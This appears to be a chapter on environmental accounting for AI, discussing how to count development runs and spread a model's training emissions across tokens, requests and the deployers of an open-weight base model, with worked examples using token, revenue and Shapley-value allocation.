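A company's annual environmental accounts include a failed training run like any other. Failed runs are harder to include in product footprints, because a model that nobody uses generates no tokens to which its footprint can be assigned.

Failed runs on the way to a released model are the easiest case. They count toward that model's footprint, much as the metal a factory cuts away counts toward the footprint of the finished part. Plociennik, Watjanatepin and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Life Cycle Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Applications* that analysts should add up the emissions of repeated training runs. At Kyutai, 42% of runs failed, but the team stopped most of them early and they used only 10% of the computing.

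Some experimental models are eventually released. BigScience released a small BLOOM model with about a billion parameters, and the GPU electricity for models of that size emitted 9.1 tonnes. If those tonnes are assigned to the small model's users, the large model's final run rises from 37% of the total to 43% of the remainder. Conversely, the 312 tonnes for OLMo's "final" runs include 29 tonnes for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those 29 tonnes as development cuts the final runs' share from 66% to 60%.

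Ablation studies are harder to classify. Kyutai ran most of them after the final model was finished, so they did not contribute to it. They helped readers of the scientific paper understand why the model worked. López-Rauhut and colleagues still count them because their functional unit is developing a speech model and releasing it publicly, and the paper was part of the release. Counting them would be more debatable if the functional unit were one minute of conversation.

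The hardest case is a large model that the developer finishes and shelves. Suppose the developer in the running example also trained a model that it decided not to release, and the training emitted 6,000 tonnes. If these emissions were left out of all product footprints, no customer would account for them. Adding them to the base model would raise its training emissions to 16,000 tonnes, although the bank and the hospital group had no say in the shelved project. Dividing them by benefit is impractical, because the lessons may help both the developer's next model and its competitors. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can skip expensive experiments by learning from those ahead.

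The most workable rule is probably to treat emissions from shelved models and general research as the developer's overhead, and spread them across the models it releases in the same period. This counts all the emissions and assigns them to the party that chose to produce them. However, it makes new laboratories look worse than established ones, whose earlier research was counted in past years.

A similar problem arises when a developer keeps updating a model long after release. The developer can either treat each update as a new model or add the extra emissions to the original's total. Plociennik and colleagues ask how much of the earlier versions' impact a later version should inherit. This matters a great deal for Apertus 1.5, whose developers continued training an existing model. Its logged runs used about 1.1 GWh, whereas the original's main training used about 5 GWh. Counting only the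 new runs makes Apertus 1.5 look very efficient, but leaves out the training it was built on.

### Reporting tiers and category rules

Bashir and colleagues propose that developers report in three tiers. The first covers information available now, the second requires data that most companies don't yet collect, and the third depends on the industry agreeing on a method.

| Choice | Reportable now | Needs more data | Needs agreement |
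|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Final run | Experiments and data processing | How to share a base model's training among those who build on it |
| Power | Whole system during the final run | Whole system during all activities | How to split power that several customers share |
| Hardware | Public estimates | Data from the actual hardware supply chain | A standard method of calculation |
| Grid | Annual local average | Hourly local figures | Average or marginal, location-based or market-based |

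(A marginal figure counts the emissions of whichever power stations respond to extra demand, not the average of all of them.)

BLOOM's 50.5-tonne figure covers roughly the same processes as the tier that companies could report now. That tier would be a clear improvement on GPU electricity alone, but covering only the final run is a serious weakness. ISO 14044 typically lets an analyst leave out only processes that contribute less than about 1% of energy or mass, and development accounted for between a third and 96% of the total in the projects above. Bashir and colleagues ask companies to estimate the size of anything they leave out. A company that can do this for its experiments already has much of the data for the next tier.

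A single ratio would close much of the gap. Bashir and colleagues suggest dividing a project's total GPU-hours by those of the final run, and they estimate a ratio of 2 to 3 for familiar designs and up to 25 for new ones. Olmo 3's ratio is 5.6, so even a fairly conventional language model can exceed the lower range. Morrison and colleagues also want developers to publish a multiplier, but theirs leaves the final run out of the numerator and counts only development, which gives 4.6 for the same project. Developers would need to agree on one version for their figures to be comparable.

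Other industries use product category rules to decide what to count. Under ISO 14025, these rules list the life-cycle stages that every company must include in an environmental declaration for a given type of product, so that competing manufacturers count the same things. No such rules exist for training an AI model.

Bashir and colleagues think full rules would be premature because the field has not agreed on the scope and has too little evidence to impose one method. The evidence is thin. Detailed measurements come from a handful of open projects, and the largest known training runs use over 200,000 MWh, hundreds of times as much as BLOOM's. The way models are developed is also changing quickly. A rule that added a fixed 50% for development would have suited the OLMo models of 2025 but would have missed most of Olmo 3's emissions.

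Plociennik and colleagues suggest starting with separate categories, such as language models and systems that detect objects in images, and setting standard boundaries for each. That would avoid applying one multiplier to models as different as BLOOM and Moshi. In December 2025, the industry group Open Compute Project and the German research institute Fraunhofer IZM announced an effort to write category rules for data-centre equipment. Those rules could standardise the manufacturing figures, but developers would still decide which experiments to count.

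## Spreading training emissions over a model's use

A bank that buys a million tokens needs a figure for the training emissions behind them, wherever the developer draws the boundary of training. In the running example, amortisation gives 100 grams, but this assumes the model will process 100 trillion tokens in total.

*Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) argues that the GHG Protocol's rule against amortising capital goods applies only to a company's own capital goods, not to how a supplier spreads emissions, such as those from training, over the services it sells. This is probably right, since Category 1 requires customers to include a supplier's emissions from earlier years.

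### Training's share of the footprint

Bashir and colleagues write training's share of the footprint as

f = T / (T + N × c)

where T is the model's total training emissions, N is the number of units of use over its lifetime, and c is the emissions from running one unit. Each unit carries T/N of training and c of operation. Dividing T/N by the sum of the two, then multiplying top and bottom by N, gives the formula.

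Suppose the model in the running example uses 0.8 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours per million. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives this figure as a deliberately cautious estimate for a leading model, and it is above Google's published figure for its Gemini assistant. A PUE of 1.1 raises the energy use to 0.88 kilowatt-hours. At the US grid average of 341 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.30 kg of CO2e per million tokens. (This replaces the round 200 grams assumed earlier.)

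| Lifetime tokens | Training (kg per million tokens) | Operation (kg per million tokens) | Total | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 77% |
| 100 trillion | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 25% |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 3% |

Training and operating emissions are equal when lifetime use is about 33 trillion tokens (T divided by c). An error in estimating lifetime use changes the customer's total a great deal below that point, but hardly at all far above it. Raising lifetime use from 10 to 100 trillion tokens cuts the total per million tokens by more than two thirds, while another tenfold increase cuts it by less than a quarter.

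Training's share also depends on how cleanly the model runs. If the cloud company served the model from the 50-gram grid instead, operation would fall to 44 grams per million tokens, and training's share at 100 trillion tokens would rise from 25% to 69% with training emissions unchanged. Because a high share can result from heavy training, light use or clean operation, customers comparing two models should look at emissions in kilograms rather than training's share.

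### A worked company

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* applies the same arithmetic to FinCo, the invented financial firm in its $100,000 example. FinCo buys 17.6 billion tokens, three quarters of them input (the text it sends) and the rest output (the text the model writes). Input takes 0.32 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens and output takes 0.96. With a PUE of 1.45 and a grid in the eastern US that emits 282 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity use emits about 3.5 tonnes.

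FinCo's model has the same training emissions (10,000 tonnes) and lifetime use (100 trillion tokens) as the running example, so training adds 0.1 kg per million tokens, or 1.8 tonnes for FinCo's use. Including a small amount for making the chips, the total is 5.4 tonnes, about 32% of it from training. If clean-power contracts cover half of the electricity, the total drops to 3.7 tonnes and training's share rises to 47%. With Google's figures for Gemini, which reflect its own clean-power contracts, the total is 3.2 tonnes and training's share is 56%.

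This range of 32% to 56% comes from differences in the electricity, although the white paper's summary attributes it to uncertainty about lifetime tokens. Every estimate in the range assumes 100 trillion lifetime tokens and uses the same training figure, 1.8 tonnes. When the white paper varies lifetime use from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, training's share falls from 83% to 5%.

Bashir and colleagues find a similarly wide range of results for a larger model, whose training used about 45,000 megawatt-hours, nearly twice as much as in the running example. The table gives training's share at four levels of daily use. The narrow boundary counts only the final training run, and the wide one also counts experiments and data processing.

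| Boundary | 10 million requests a day | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Wide | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

The shares in the two rows imply that the wide boundary makes T about five times larger, the same ratio as for BLOOM. If the model lasts between 13 and 25 months, and training and operation use the same grid, a share of 63% at 100 million requests a day implies that each request uses roughly 0.35 to 0.7 watt-hours. Google's published median for a Gemini text prompt is 0.24 watt-hours, and at that level every share in the table would be higher.

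Bashir and colleagues conclude that errors in forecasting lifetime use matter most for popular models, while the choice of boundary matters most for little-used ones. The formula alone doesn't support this, because training emissions (T) and lifetime use (N) affect the result only through their ratio. Overcounting training emissions fivefold has the same effect as forecasting a fifth of the true use, however popular the model is. To support the conclusion, we would need evidence that forecasts are off by larger factors for popular models than for little-used ones.

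### Choosing the unit of use

So far N has counted tokens, but it could also count requests, seconds of computing or finished tasks. Life-cycle analysts have faced the same choice of unit in transport, where a bus looks bad per vehicle-kilometre but good per passenger-kilometre. ISO 14044 requires the unit to be clearly defined and measurable. For a comparison between products, it must also represent the same function at the same quality.

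The choice can reverse the order of the three deployers in the running example. Llopis-Garcia compiled typical request sizes, mostly from published usage records. A short chat exchange has 928 input tokens and 282 output tokens. A document-heavy one has 3,293 and 383. An agentic coding request has 84,600 input tokens and only 400 output tokens, and 91% of the input is cached, meaning the system has already processed it and stored the result. Suppose the bank's requests look like short chats, the hospital group's like document work and the software firm's like agentic coding. If they use the same 30, 20 and 50 trillion tokens as before, the 10,000 tonnes of training emissions would divide as follows.

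| Unit of use | Software firm (tonnes) | Bank (tonnes) | Hospital group (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token of any kind | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Request | 190 | 8,040 | 1,770 |
| Output token | 250 | 7,510 | 2,240 |
| Token weighted by energy | 1,530 | 5,510 | 2,960 |

The last row uses Llopis-Garcia's estimates that an ordinary input token takes 0.30 times the energy of an output token, and a cached one 0.05 times. The cached figure is weaker because no one has published a direct measurement of it.

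Requests are easy to count, and most developers already track them, but they vary so much in size that the count is misleading. Bashir and colleagues estimate that a 4,000-token conversation takes about six times as much computing as a one-word classification on the same model, and that computing varies more than 25-fold across types of task. In the example, one coding request takes about 12 times as much energy as one chat exchange. Counting requests assigns both the same share of training emissions, so the bank is assigned 80% of those emissions although it uses 55% of the energy.

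Tokens follow the computing more closely and appear on customers' bills. But a plain token count treats cached input like newly written text, which is why the software firm's share is 5,000 tonnes by tokens and 1,530 by energy. Counting only output tokens overcorrects, because the model still has to read all that code. Tokens also differ somewhat between developers, since each model splits text in its own way, and they have no agreed meaning for images or sound.

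Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Bashir and colleagues regard them as the main weakness of tokens as a unit, because a short reasoning step can take more computing than a much longer simple answer. Llopis-Garcia, by contrast, argues that reasoning raises the number of tokens without changing the energy per token. On that view, tokens work well enough as long as the count includes the hidden working, as bills for direct access usually do. An estimate based on messages has to add the hidden working, which Llopis-Garcia does by multiplying the output of a reasoning message by 25, with a plausible range of 10 to 50.

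Even a complete count can mislead. If the developer switched on reasoning by default and this tripled the model's tokens to 300 trillion, training would fall from 100 to 33 grams per million tokens while users got the same number of answers. According to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, token counts mostly reflect computing effort and have grown faster than actual use. So a falling figure per token doesn't show that the same work now carries less training. (Whether this rewards heavy use is a separate question about incentives.)

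A device-second is one second of work by a GPU or other processor. It tracks the use of equipment better than tokens do, and it works for text, images and speech. This makes it the best candidate for comparing different kinds of model, whose energy use can vary widely. Generating an image, for example, takes around 1,000 times as much energy as classifying a piece of text. But customers can't see or check device-seconds, many providers don't measure them for each request, and a new chip does more work in a second than an old one.

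The remaining option is to spread training emissions over the value that the model delivers. An article from the Green Software Foundation, which develops standards for measuring software's emissions, argues for using completed tasks and delivered value as the measure instead of computing. This comes closest to what a customer wants to know. For the hospital group, a drafted letter of 3,676 tokens would carry 0.4 grams of emissions from training and 1.1 grams from operation. Counting letters works because the task is well defined, though it would make a weak model look better than it is if doctors had to rewrite its letters. Measuring value in money is much worse, because if the software firm doubled the price of its assistant, training emissions per dollar of sales would halve without any change in the computing.

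Units that divide the emissions more fairly are harder to forecast. A developer that counts requests needs to predict only how many will arrive, while one that counts tokens must also predict how long the requests will be, and one that counts device-seconds must predict how difficult they will be. Bashir and colleagues recommend tokens for models that handle only text, and device-seconds when a developer handles several media or compares itself with others. They also recommend that developers publish a second unit alongside the main one.

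For text models, weighting tokens by energy seems the best compromise, because many bills already list input, cached and output tokens separately. Llopis-Garcia does this for the emissions from running a model but spreads training emissions over unweighted tokens, arguing that these are what the developer sells. In the example, that would assign the software firm half of the training emissions, although it accounts for only about 15% of the energy.

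### Why nobody knows lifetime use in advance

Owners can predict a server's working life fairly well because servers are expensive and slow to replace. A model's working life is harder to predict because it ends when something better appears, not when the model wears out, and a developer can't know at training time when a competitor will release a better model.

Bashir and colleagues put the lifespan of leading models, before their developers withdraw or replace them, at 13 to 25 months. Claude 2 lasted about 13 months, Llama 2 about 14, GPT-3.5 Turbo about 16 and GPT-4 about 25. Hosting companies' commitments to customers are a little shorter. According to Llopis-Garcia, Amazon's Bedrock service promised at least 12 months for models launched before September 2026. Microsoft's Foundry service generally sets retirement at 18 months and closes a model to new customers after 12.

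A factor of two in lifespan is small compared with the uncertainty about how much people will use the model in that time. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* bases its 100 trillion tokens on about 100 million daily users, 500 tokens per query and two years of service. That total requires each user to make nearly three queries a day.

Llopis-Garcia starts from what is apparently the only token volume a developer has disclosed for a single model. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its coding model GPT-5-Codex had served over 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks. At that rate, it would serve 1.9 trillion a day, or 695 trillion over a 12-month life. Spread over that many tokens, the running example's training emissions would fall from 100 grams per million to 14, and their share of the footprint from 25% to about 5%.

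The 695 trillion figure is no more reliable than the 100 trillion, as Llopis-Garcia acknowledges. It extrapolates a year of use from three weeks of data on one unusually fast-growing coding model, and OpenAI did not say whether its count included input or cached text. Llopis-Garcia thinks the early rate overstates the lifetime average, but it could also understate the average for a product that is still growing. The method then divides Meta's published training emissions for its Llama 3.1 models by OpenAI's volume. No model has both those emissions and that volume, and the largest Llama 3.1 model is used far less.

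Total demand has also grown too fast for past use to be a good guide. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts the company's own monthly count at 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. At the May 2026 rate, Google processes 100 trillion tokens in about a day. These counts cover all of Google's models and products rather than one model's lifetime, but they suggest that a lifetime total of 100 trillion is low for a widely used model in 2026. A developer that assumed steady demand when planning a two-year model in 2024 would have underestimated demand by a very large factor.

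Demand can also jump within a model's life. According to Scope3, a company that publishes methods for estimating digital emissions, ChatGPT's traffic had been flat at around 50 million visits a day for a year, so a flat forecast was reasonable. Then OpenAI released GPT-4o, and by June 2024 traffic had risen by 55%.

For an open-weight model, the developer doesn't even know how much the model has already been used. Suppose the hospital group downloads the base model and runs its 20 trillion tokens on its own server. The developer now sees only 80 trillion tokens, so it assigns its other customers 125 grams per million tokens instead of 100. The software firm and the bank then account for the full 10,000 tonnes between them, and anything the hospital group reports for its own use pushes the total above that. Developers can estimate unseen use from download counts, surveys or samples of traffic.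 But a download may serve one hobbyist or a whole hospital group, and Bashir and colleagues expect such estimates to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

### Correcting the forecast

No method can make N certain, so developers need a way to correct their estimates. Bashir and colleagues propose that a developer start with a cautious forecast, correct it every quarter or year, and make a final correction when the model is retired. Scope3 had earlier suggested a similar schedule with monthly corrections.

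A cautious estimate of N is a low one, because a lower N gives each token a larger share of training emissions. A developer that expects between 100 and 200 trillion tokens should therefore divide by 100 trillion. If use turns out higher, the developer has assigned too much to each token at first and can reduce the rate.

To see how the correction works, suppose the developer expects the base model to process 100 trillion tokens over a year, or 8.3 trillion a month, but demand runs 55% above the forecast from the start. In the first month customers use 12.9 trillion tokens at 100 grams per million, which accounts for about 1,290 of the 10,000 tonnes of training emissions. The developer now expects customers to use 142 trillion tokens over the remaining eleven months and has 8,710 tonnes left to spread, so the new rate is 61 grams per million. This 39% drop is close to the 40% that Bashir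 and colleagues give for the effect of the ChatGPT surge. At retirement the average turns out to be 65 grams per million, so the first month's customers should have carried only about 830 tonnes.

Allocation is more troublesome when a model is used less than expected. Suppose a competitor releases a better model and the developer retires the base model after only 40 trillion tokens. At 100 grams per million tokens, customers have accounted for 4,000 tonnes, leaving 6,000 unallocated. Bashir and colleagues insist that the developer must not discard the remainder. The developer instead divides the whole 10,000 tonnes by actual use, which raises the rate to 250 grams per million tokens. If the bank bought 30% of the tokens, its share rises from the 1,200 tonnes it had reported to 3,000.

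The final settlement works only if customers act on it, and the bank may have no reason to, since its accounts for those years are already public. For changes to emission factors, Llopis-Garcia suggests that a company recalculate its base year (the year from which it measures its reductions) only if the change is significant within its total Scope 3 emissions. If the bank's Scope 3 total is a million tonnes, the missing 1,800 tonnes are 0.18% of it, and the bank would probably leave them out. The developer's own accounts still include the full 10,000 tonnes, but most deployers may only ever use the first forecast, which is a strong reason to make it low.

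Another obstacle is that developers treat usage figures as commercially sensitive. Scope3 suggests that a developer could publish only the percentage of training emissions it has not yet allocated. But if the developer in the example had also published its 10,000 tonnes and its rate of 100 grams per million tokens, a competitor who saw the unallocated share fall from 100% to 87% could calculate that the model had processed about 13 trillion tokens. To keep its volume secret, the developer would have to withhold the total or the rate, and then no outsider could check the calculation.

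### Reporting training on a separate line

As an alternative, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes that developers report training emissions separately from the per-token figure for running the model until the field agrees on how to spread them. Customers would still include training in their totals. FinCo would report 3.6 tonnes for operation and manufacturing and 1.8 tonnes for training, and if the developer later corrected its lifetime forecast, only the training figure would change.

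The separation has a precedent in SCI for AI, a specification for measuring the carbon intensity of AI systems that the Green Software Foundation ratified in 2025. It sets two scores according to who can reduce the emissions. The provider's score covers developing, training and deploying the model, and the consumer's covers inference and monitoring.

Llopis-Garcia instead keeps the final training run in the main per-token figure, because it belongs to one identifiable model and a few developers have disclosed the emissions from their final runs. A separate line covers all development, including the final run, and needs no forecast of lifetime use. For this line, Llopis-Garcia estimates that developers use 1.5 units of energy creating models for every unit they use serving them, as a central value in a range of 0.67 to 2.5. In the running example, this would add about 0.45 kg per million tokens,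 with a range of 0.2 to 0.75, to the 0.30 kg for operation.

This treats development as a running overhead, much like the rule for shelved models and general research. It avoids the problem of N but has other problems. The ratio comes mostly from estimates of company spending, which Llopis-Garcia has to use as a stand-in for energy. It is also an average for whole companies, so a customer of a small, cheaply developed model would carry the same ratio as a customer of the most expensive one. And if a developer stopped all research, its ratio would fall to zero while people went on using models that had taken a great deal of energy to make.

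A separate line for training emissions is clearly better for customers who want to see what they can change. The bank can choose a smaller model or a cleaner region, and a combined figure obscures the effect. But a separate line is easy to drop. Google's published emissions per Gemini prompt leave out training, as does the figure that the French developer Mistral AI publishes for a response from its assistant. The omission may be a few per cent of the footprint for a model with billions of requests a day, but it is at least 94% for one with 10 million, based on the shares that Bashir and colleagues calculate.

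Developers could reduce that risk by publishing the training total in tonnes along with the rate per million tokens. The total remains correct however long the model lasts, and customers who doubt the developer's N can substitute their own. Meta already publishes totals for its Llama models. For Llama 3.3 it reports 7 million GPU-hours and emissions of 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method. By the market-based method, which counts Meta's purchases of renewable power, it reports zero, so the rate per token would also be zero.

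## Dividing a base model's training among those who build on it

Meta publishes total training emissions for its Llama models, but a bank that builds a product on one still has to decide how much of the total belongs in its own emissions accounts. The bank can't calculate its share by amortising the total over every token the model generates, because an open-weight model may have thousands of deployers and no one can count all their tokens.

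Bashir and colleagues point out that if every deployer reports all the training emissions, the same tonnes are counted thousands of times across company accounts, but if no deployer reports any, the tonnes may not appear anywhere. If 5,000 organisations download the base model in the running example and each reports the full 10,000 tonnes, together they report 50 million. This differs from the overlap between scopes that the GHG Protocol accepts, where the customers' shares can still add up to 10,000 tonnes.

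Any part of the training footprint that deployers leave out should appear in the developer's own accounts, but it may not. A developer that rents its computing can leave out Scope 3 emissions, and a temporary research project such as BigScience, which built BLOOM, may never publish company accounts.

If every deployer reported a base model's full training emissions, the combined total could far exceed the real emissions. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, emitted about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. If each download stood for a separate deployer, their reports would add up to more than 300 million tonnes. Most deployers would also struggle to report accurate figures, since fewer than 0.2% of the site's model pages have the emissions field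 filled in.

### Why the ISO procedures fit badly

ISO 14044 has a stepwise procedure for a process that several products share. The analyst should first try to avoid dividing the emissions, either by splitting the process into parts that each serve one product or by expanding the system under study. If neither works, the analyst divides the emissions according to a physical relationship between the products or, if that isn't possible, another relationship such as their economic value.

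A base model's training can't be split into separate processes for each deployer, because it produces a single set of parameters and every deployer downloads all of them.

Expanding the system works well for a plant that burns fuel to make both heat and electricity. This example comes from ISO's *Environmental management* (2020), an amendment that adds guidance on allocation to ISO 14044. To find the heat's footprint, the analyst takes the plant's total and subtracts what other power stations would have emitted to make the same electricity.

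By this method, the bank's share is the base model's 10,000 tonnes of training emissions minus the emissions that the other two deployers avoided by using the model. If the software firm would otherwise have trained its own model, emitting 8,000 tonnes, and the hospital group one emitting 3,000, the bank's share is 10,000 minus 11,000, or −1,000 tonnes. If both would otherwise have downloaded another existing open model, they avoided no training emissions, and the bank's share is the full 10,000 tonnes.

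Bashir and colleagues reject system expansion because the deployers' products are not substitutes for each other. ISO's condition is slightly different, since its method depends on what each product replaces elsewhere in the market. System expansion is hard to apply here mainly because no one knows what the deployers would have used instead. ISO warns that the method works poorly when a product has no alternative, and that different ways of expanding the system can give very different results.

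A physical share has the advantage that deployers can easily count tokens on their own servers, but Bashir and colleagues object that no one can observe the total for an open-weight model. ISO's guidance suggests a more basic objection, which would remain even with perfect data. A physical share is valid only if the analyst can vary the amount of one product independently and this changes the inputs or emissions. *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044* calls processes whose outputs can vary in this way "combined production."

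A lorry that carries two kinds of goods meets ISO's test, since adding weight to either load burns more fuel. Running a model meets it too, because every extra token takes extra electricity. Training does not, because the training run would still have emitted 10,000 tonnes if the hospital group had drafted twice as many letters. Developers may train larger models when they expect more use, but that depends on their forecast for the whole market and hardly at all on any one deployer's tokens. Splitting training emissions by tokens is therefore a convention, even if a sensible one.

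An economic share normally uses the price of each product as it leaves the shared process. Copies of an open-weight model are free, so the analyst must instead use the revenue from whatever the deployers build. Bashir and colleagues expect companies to keep that revenue secret. Some deployers don't have such a figure. A bank that puts a free chatbot on its website would have to guess how much of its income the chatbot brought in.

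ISO acknowledges that allocation methods "reflect value choices", whether or not the analyst intends them to. For a base model, the choice of method can affect the result more than any measurement does.

### Splitting 10,000 tonnes among three deployers

Suppose the developer releases the base model openly and only the software firm, the bank and the hospital group use it, each on its own servers. Over the model's life they process 60, 30 and 10 trillion tokens (instead of the 50, 30 and 20 assumed earlier). The hospital group also sells its letter-drafting tool to other hospitals. It earns 60% of the three deployers' combined revenue from the model, while the software firm and the bank earn 20% each.

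Allocating the training emissions by tokens gives the software firm 6,000 tonnes, the bank 3,000 and the hospital group 1,000. Allocating them by revenue gives 2,000, 2,000 and 6,000 tonnes, respectively. The change of rule alone makes the hospital group's share six times larger.

Another method, the Shapley value, divides a shared cost according to how much each party adds to it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951. It measures how much the total cost rises as the parties join a project one at a time. Each party's increase depends on the order of joining, so the method averages it over every possible order.

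If all three deployers need the full model, whoever joins first adds 10,000 tonnes, because the developer must train the model for them. The other two add nothing, since the model already exists. The three deployers can join in six orders, and each comes first in two of them, so each deployer's average is 20,000 divided by six, or about 3,333 tonnes.

Now suppose that drafting letters needs only a smaller model, whose training would have emitted 4,000 tonnes. The software firm and the bank still need the full model, which can also draft the letters. The table shows how many tonnes each party adds in each order.

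| Order of joining | Software firm | Bank | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm, bank, hospital group | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Software firm, hospital group, bank | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank, software firm, hospital group | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Bank, hospital group, software firm | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Hospital group, software firm, bank | 6,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Hospital group, bank, software firm | 0 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
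| Sum | 26,000 | 26,000 | 8,000 |
| Average (sum divided by six) | 4,333 | 4,333 | 1,333 |

In the first four rows, the software firm or the bank joins first and the developer trains the full model, so the later parties add nothing. In the last two rows, the hospital group joins first and needs only the 4,000-tonne model. The next party needs the full model, which raises the total by 6,000 tonnes to 10,000. The last party adds nothing.

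A shortcut gives the same answer. All three deployers need at least 4,000 tonnes of training, so they split that amount equally, at 1,333 tonnes each. Only the software firm and the bank need the other 6,000, so they take another 3,000 each. Economists proposed this shortcut in 1973 for dividing the cost of an airport runway between small aircraft and large ones that need a longer runway.

The Shapley value has three properties that most people would want from a fair rule. The shares add up to the total, parties in the same position get the same share, and a party that never adds to the cost gets none of it. It is the only method that has all three and also meets a more technical condition, that a party's shares of two separate costs add up to its share of the two combined.

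Its weakness here is that it ignores how much each party uses the model. If a hobbyist who also needed the full model downloaded it for a weekend, they would be assigned 3,000 tonnes, the same as the software firm, because all four parties would split the first 4,000 tonnes and three of them would split the rest. The runway rule avoids this by counting landings instead of aircraft owners. Counting each token as a separate party does the same here. All 100 trillion tokens then share the first 4,000 tonnes, and the 90 trillion that need the full model share the other 6,000.

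| Rule | Software firm (tonnes) | Bank (tonnes) | Hospital group (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Revenue | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Shapley value, all need the full model | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Shapley value, hospital group needs a smaller one | 4,333 | 4,333 | 1,333 |
| The same, with each token as a party | 6,400 | 3,200 | 400 |

The last row seems the fairest of the five because it reflects both how much each deployer uses the model and how large a model its work requires. It is also the hardest to calculate.

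### The data each rule needs

Every rule starts from the 10,000-tonne total, which the developer can calculate only with information from its cloud company. The rules differ in what else they need.

| Rule | Data needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Each deployer's tokens and the total | Deployers know their own, but no one knows the total |
| Revenue | Each deployer's revenue from the model | The deployers, usually in confidence |
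| Shapley value, equal needs | A list of all the deployers | No one, since websites that host models see only downloads |
| Shapley value, different needs | The list, and the training emissions of the smallest model that would suit each deployer | Deployers can test smaller models, and developers can estimate what training them emits |
| Shapley value by token | All of the above except revenue | As above |

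Computer scientists have faced a similar problem in dividing the energy use of shared servers. *FaasMeter* (2024), which covers cloud services that run many customers' small programs on the same machines, treats the Shapley value as the gold standard but concludes that exact values are impractical because they require an energy figure for every combination of programs. The number of combinations grows from seven for three programs to more than a billion for 30. FaasMeter approximates instead, and splits the power that idle servers draw evenly among the programs, by the same logic that gives each deployer 3,333 tonnes. Han, Kakadia and colleagues (2025) built Fair-CO2, which approximates the Shapley value for cloud computing, and used simulated workloads to show that it stays close to the exact value at scale.

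The arithmetic is easy for a base model, because the runway shortcut avoids the need to examine every combination, but information about who the deployers are and what they would have needed is missing. This is less of a problem in a supply chain with a dominant buyer. *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* applies the Shapley value to chains led by companies such as Walmart and describes the result as transparent and easy to compute. An open-weight model has no such buyer, because anyone can download it without signing a contract.

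Fernandez and colleagues want developers to publish how much their models are used, but the developer of an open model can't do this. In their example of a small open model, OLMo 2 7B, the footprint of each use depends heavily on the number of lifetime uses until that number reaches at least tens of billions.

### Three proposed conventions

The ISO procedures don't settle the matter, so Bashir and colleagues list three conventions the industry could agree on. So far it has adopted none of them.

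Under one convention, only the organisation that trained the model reports the training emissions, and deployers report only their own fine-tuning and inference. The developer in the example reports 10,000 tonnes and the three deployers report none of it, so the total reported for training can't exceed what it emitted. The convention needs a single number, which the developer is best placed to supply. However, it conflicts with the GHG Protocol's Category 1, which applies even to a free download, and it leaves the training emissions unreported whenever the developer publishes nothing.

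The developer could also publish a factor, an amount of CO2e per download or call to the model, which deployers would multiply by their own use. Cloud companies already do something similar for their data centres. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* divides the company's Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions among all its customers according to usage. Google can do this because it sees all of the usage, and each customer can then report its portion as Scope 3.

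A factor per call would work equally well for a model that only its developer runs, but a factor per download would not. If the developer expects 2,000 downloads, the factor is 5 tonnes per download. The software firm could download the model once, process 60 trillion tokens and report 5 tonnes, while a hobbyist who downloaded it onto three computers could report 15. If people downloaded the model 100,000 times, deployers who followed the rule would report 500,000 tonnes in total, fifty times what the training emitted. Anyone can also upload a copy to another website, where the developer can't count the downloads.

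The last convention lets each deployer declare a fraction of the training emissions and explain its method. The developer only has to provide the total, but the fractions need not add up to one. If each deployer in the example chose the rule in the earlier table that gave it the smallest share, the software firm and the bank would each use revenue and report 2,000 tonnes. The hospital group would report 400 tonnes by counting each token as a party. Together they would report 4,400 of the 10,000 tonnes, and each could defend its method.

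Bashir and colleagues suggest two precedents from other industries. One is a joint venture, whose partners report its emissions according to either their ownership shares or their control of it. They note that no one has tested this for open-weight models, and it doesn't seem to help much, because deployers that download a model neither own part of the developer nor control the training. Both methods therefore assign the training emissions to the developer. The approach would suit a model that several companies paid to train together.

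The other precedent is Catena-X, a data-sharing network for the car industry through which suppliers can pass product footprints to their buyers. A similar network could carry a model's training footprint from the developer to the deployers, but they would still need a rule for dividing it.

For models that people use only through the developer's own service, a published factor per token is the best of the three conventions. For open-weight models, reporting by the developer alone is the only convention that gives a correct total with existing data. A deployer could still state the developer's total and its own token count next to its accounts, without adding a share of that total to its own emissions. This may not give deployers enough reason to choose cleaner models.

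### Fine-tuning and modified models

Fine-tuning is easier to assign than base training because an analyst can separate it from the shared process, which is the preferred approach under ISO 14044. Suppose the bank fine-tunes the base model on its past correspondence and the computing emits 20 tonnes. Only the bank uses the result, so all 20 tonnes belong to the bank's product. The bank reports them under Scope 2 or 3, depending on whether it owns or rents the servers. If the bank pays the developer to do the fine-tuning, the developer has to keep the 20 tonnes out of the base model's total, or every other customer will be assigned part of them.

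If base training is split by tokens, the bank's version of the model has a training footprint of 3,020 tonnes, including its share of the base training. Fine-tuning is less than 1% of that total, so leaving out the base model would make the figure about 150 times too small.

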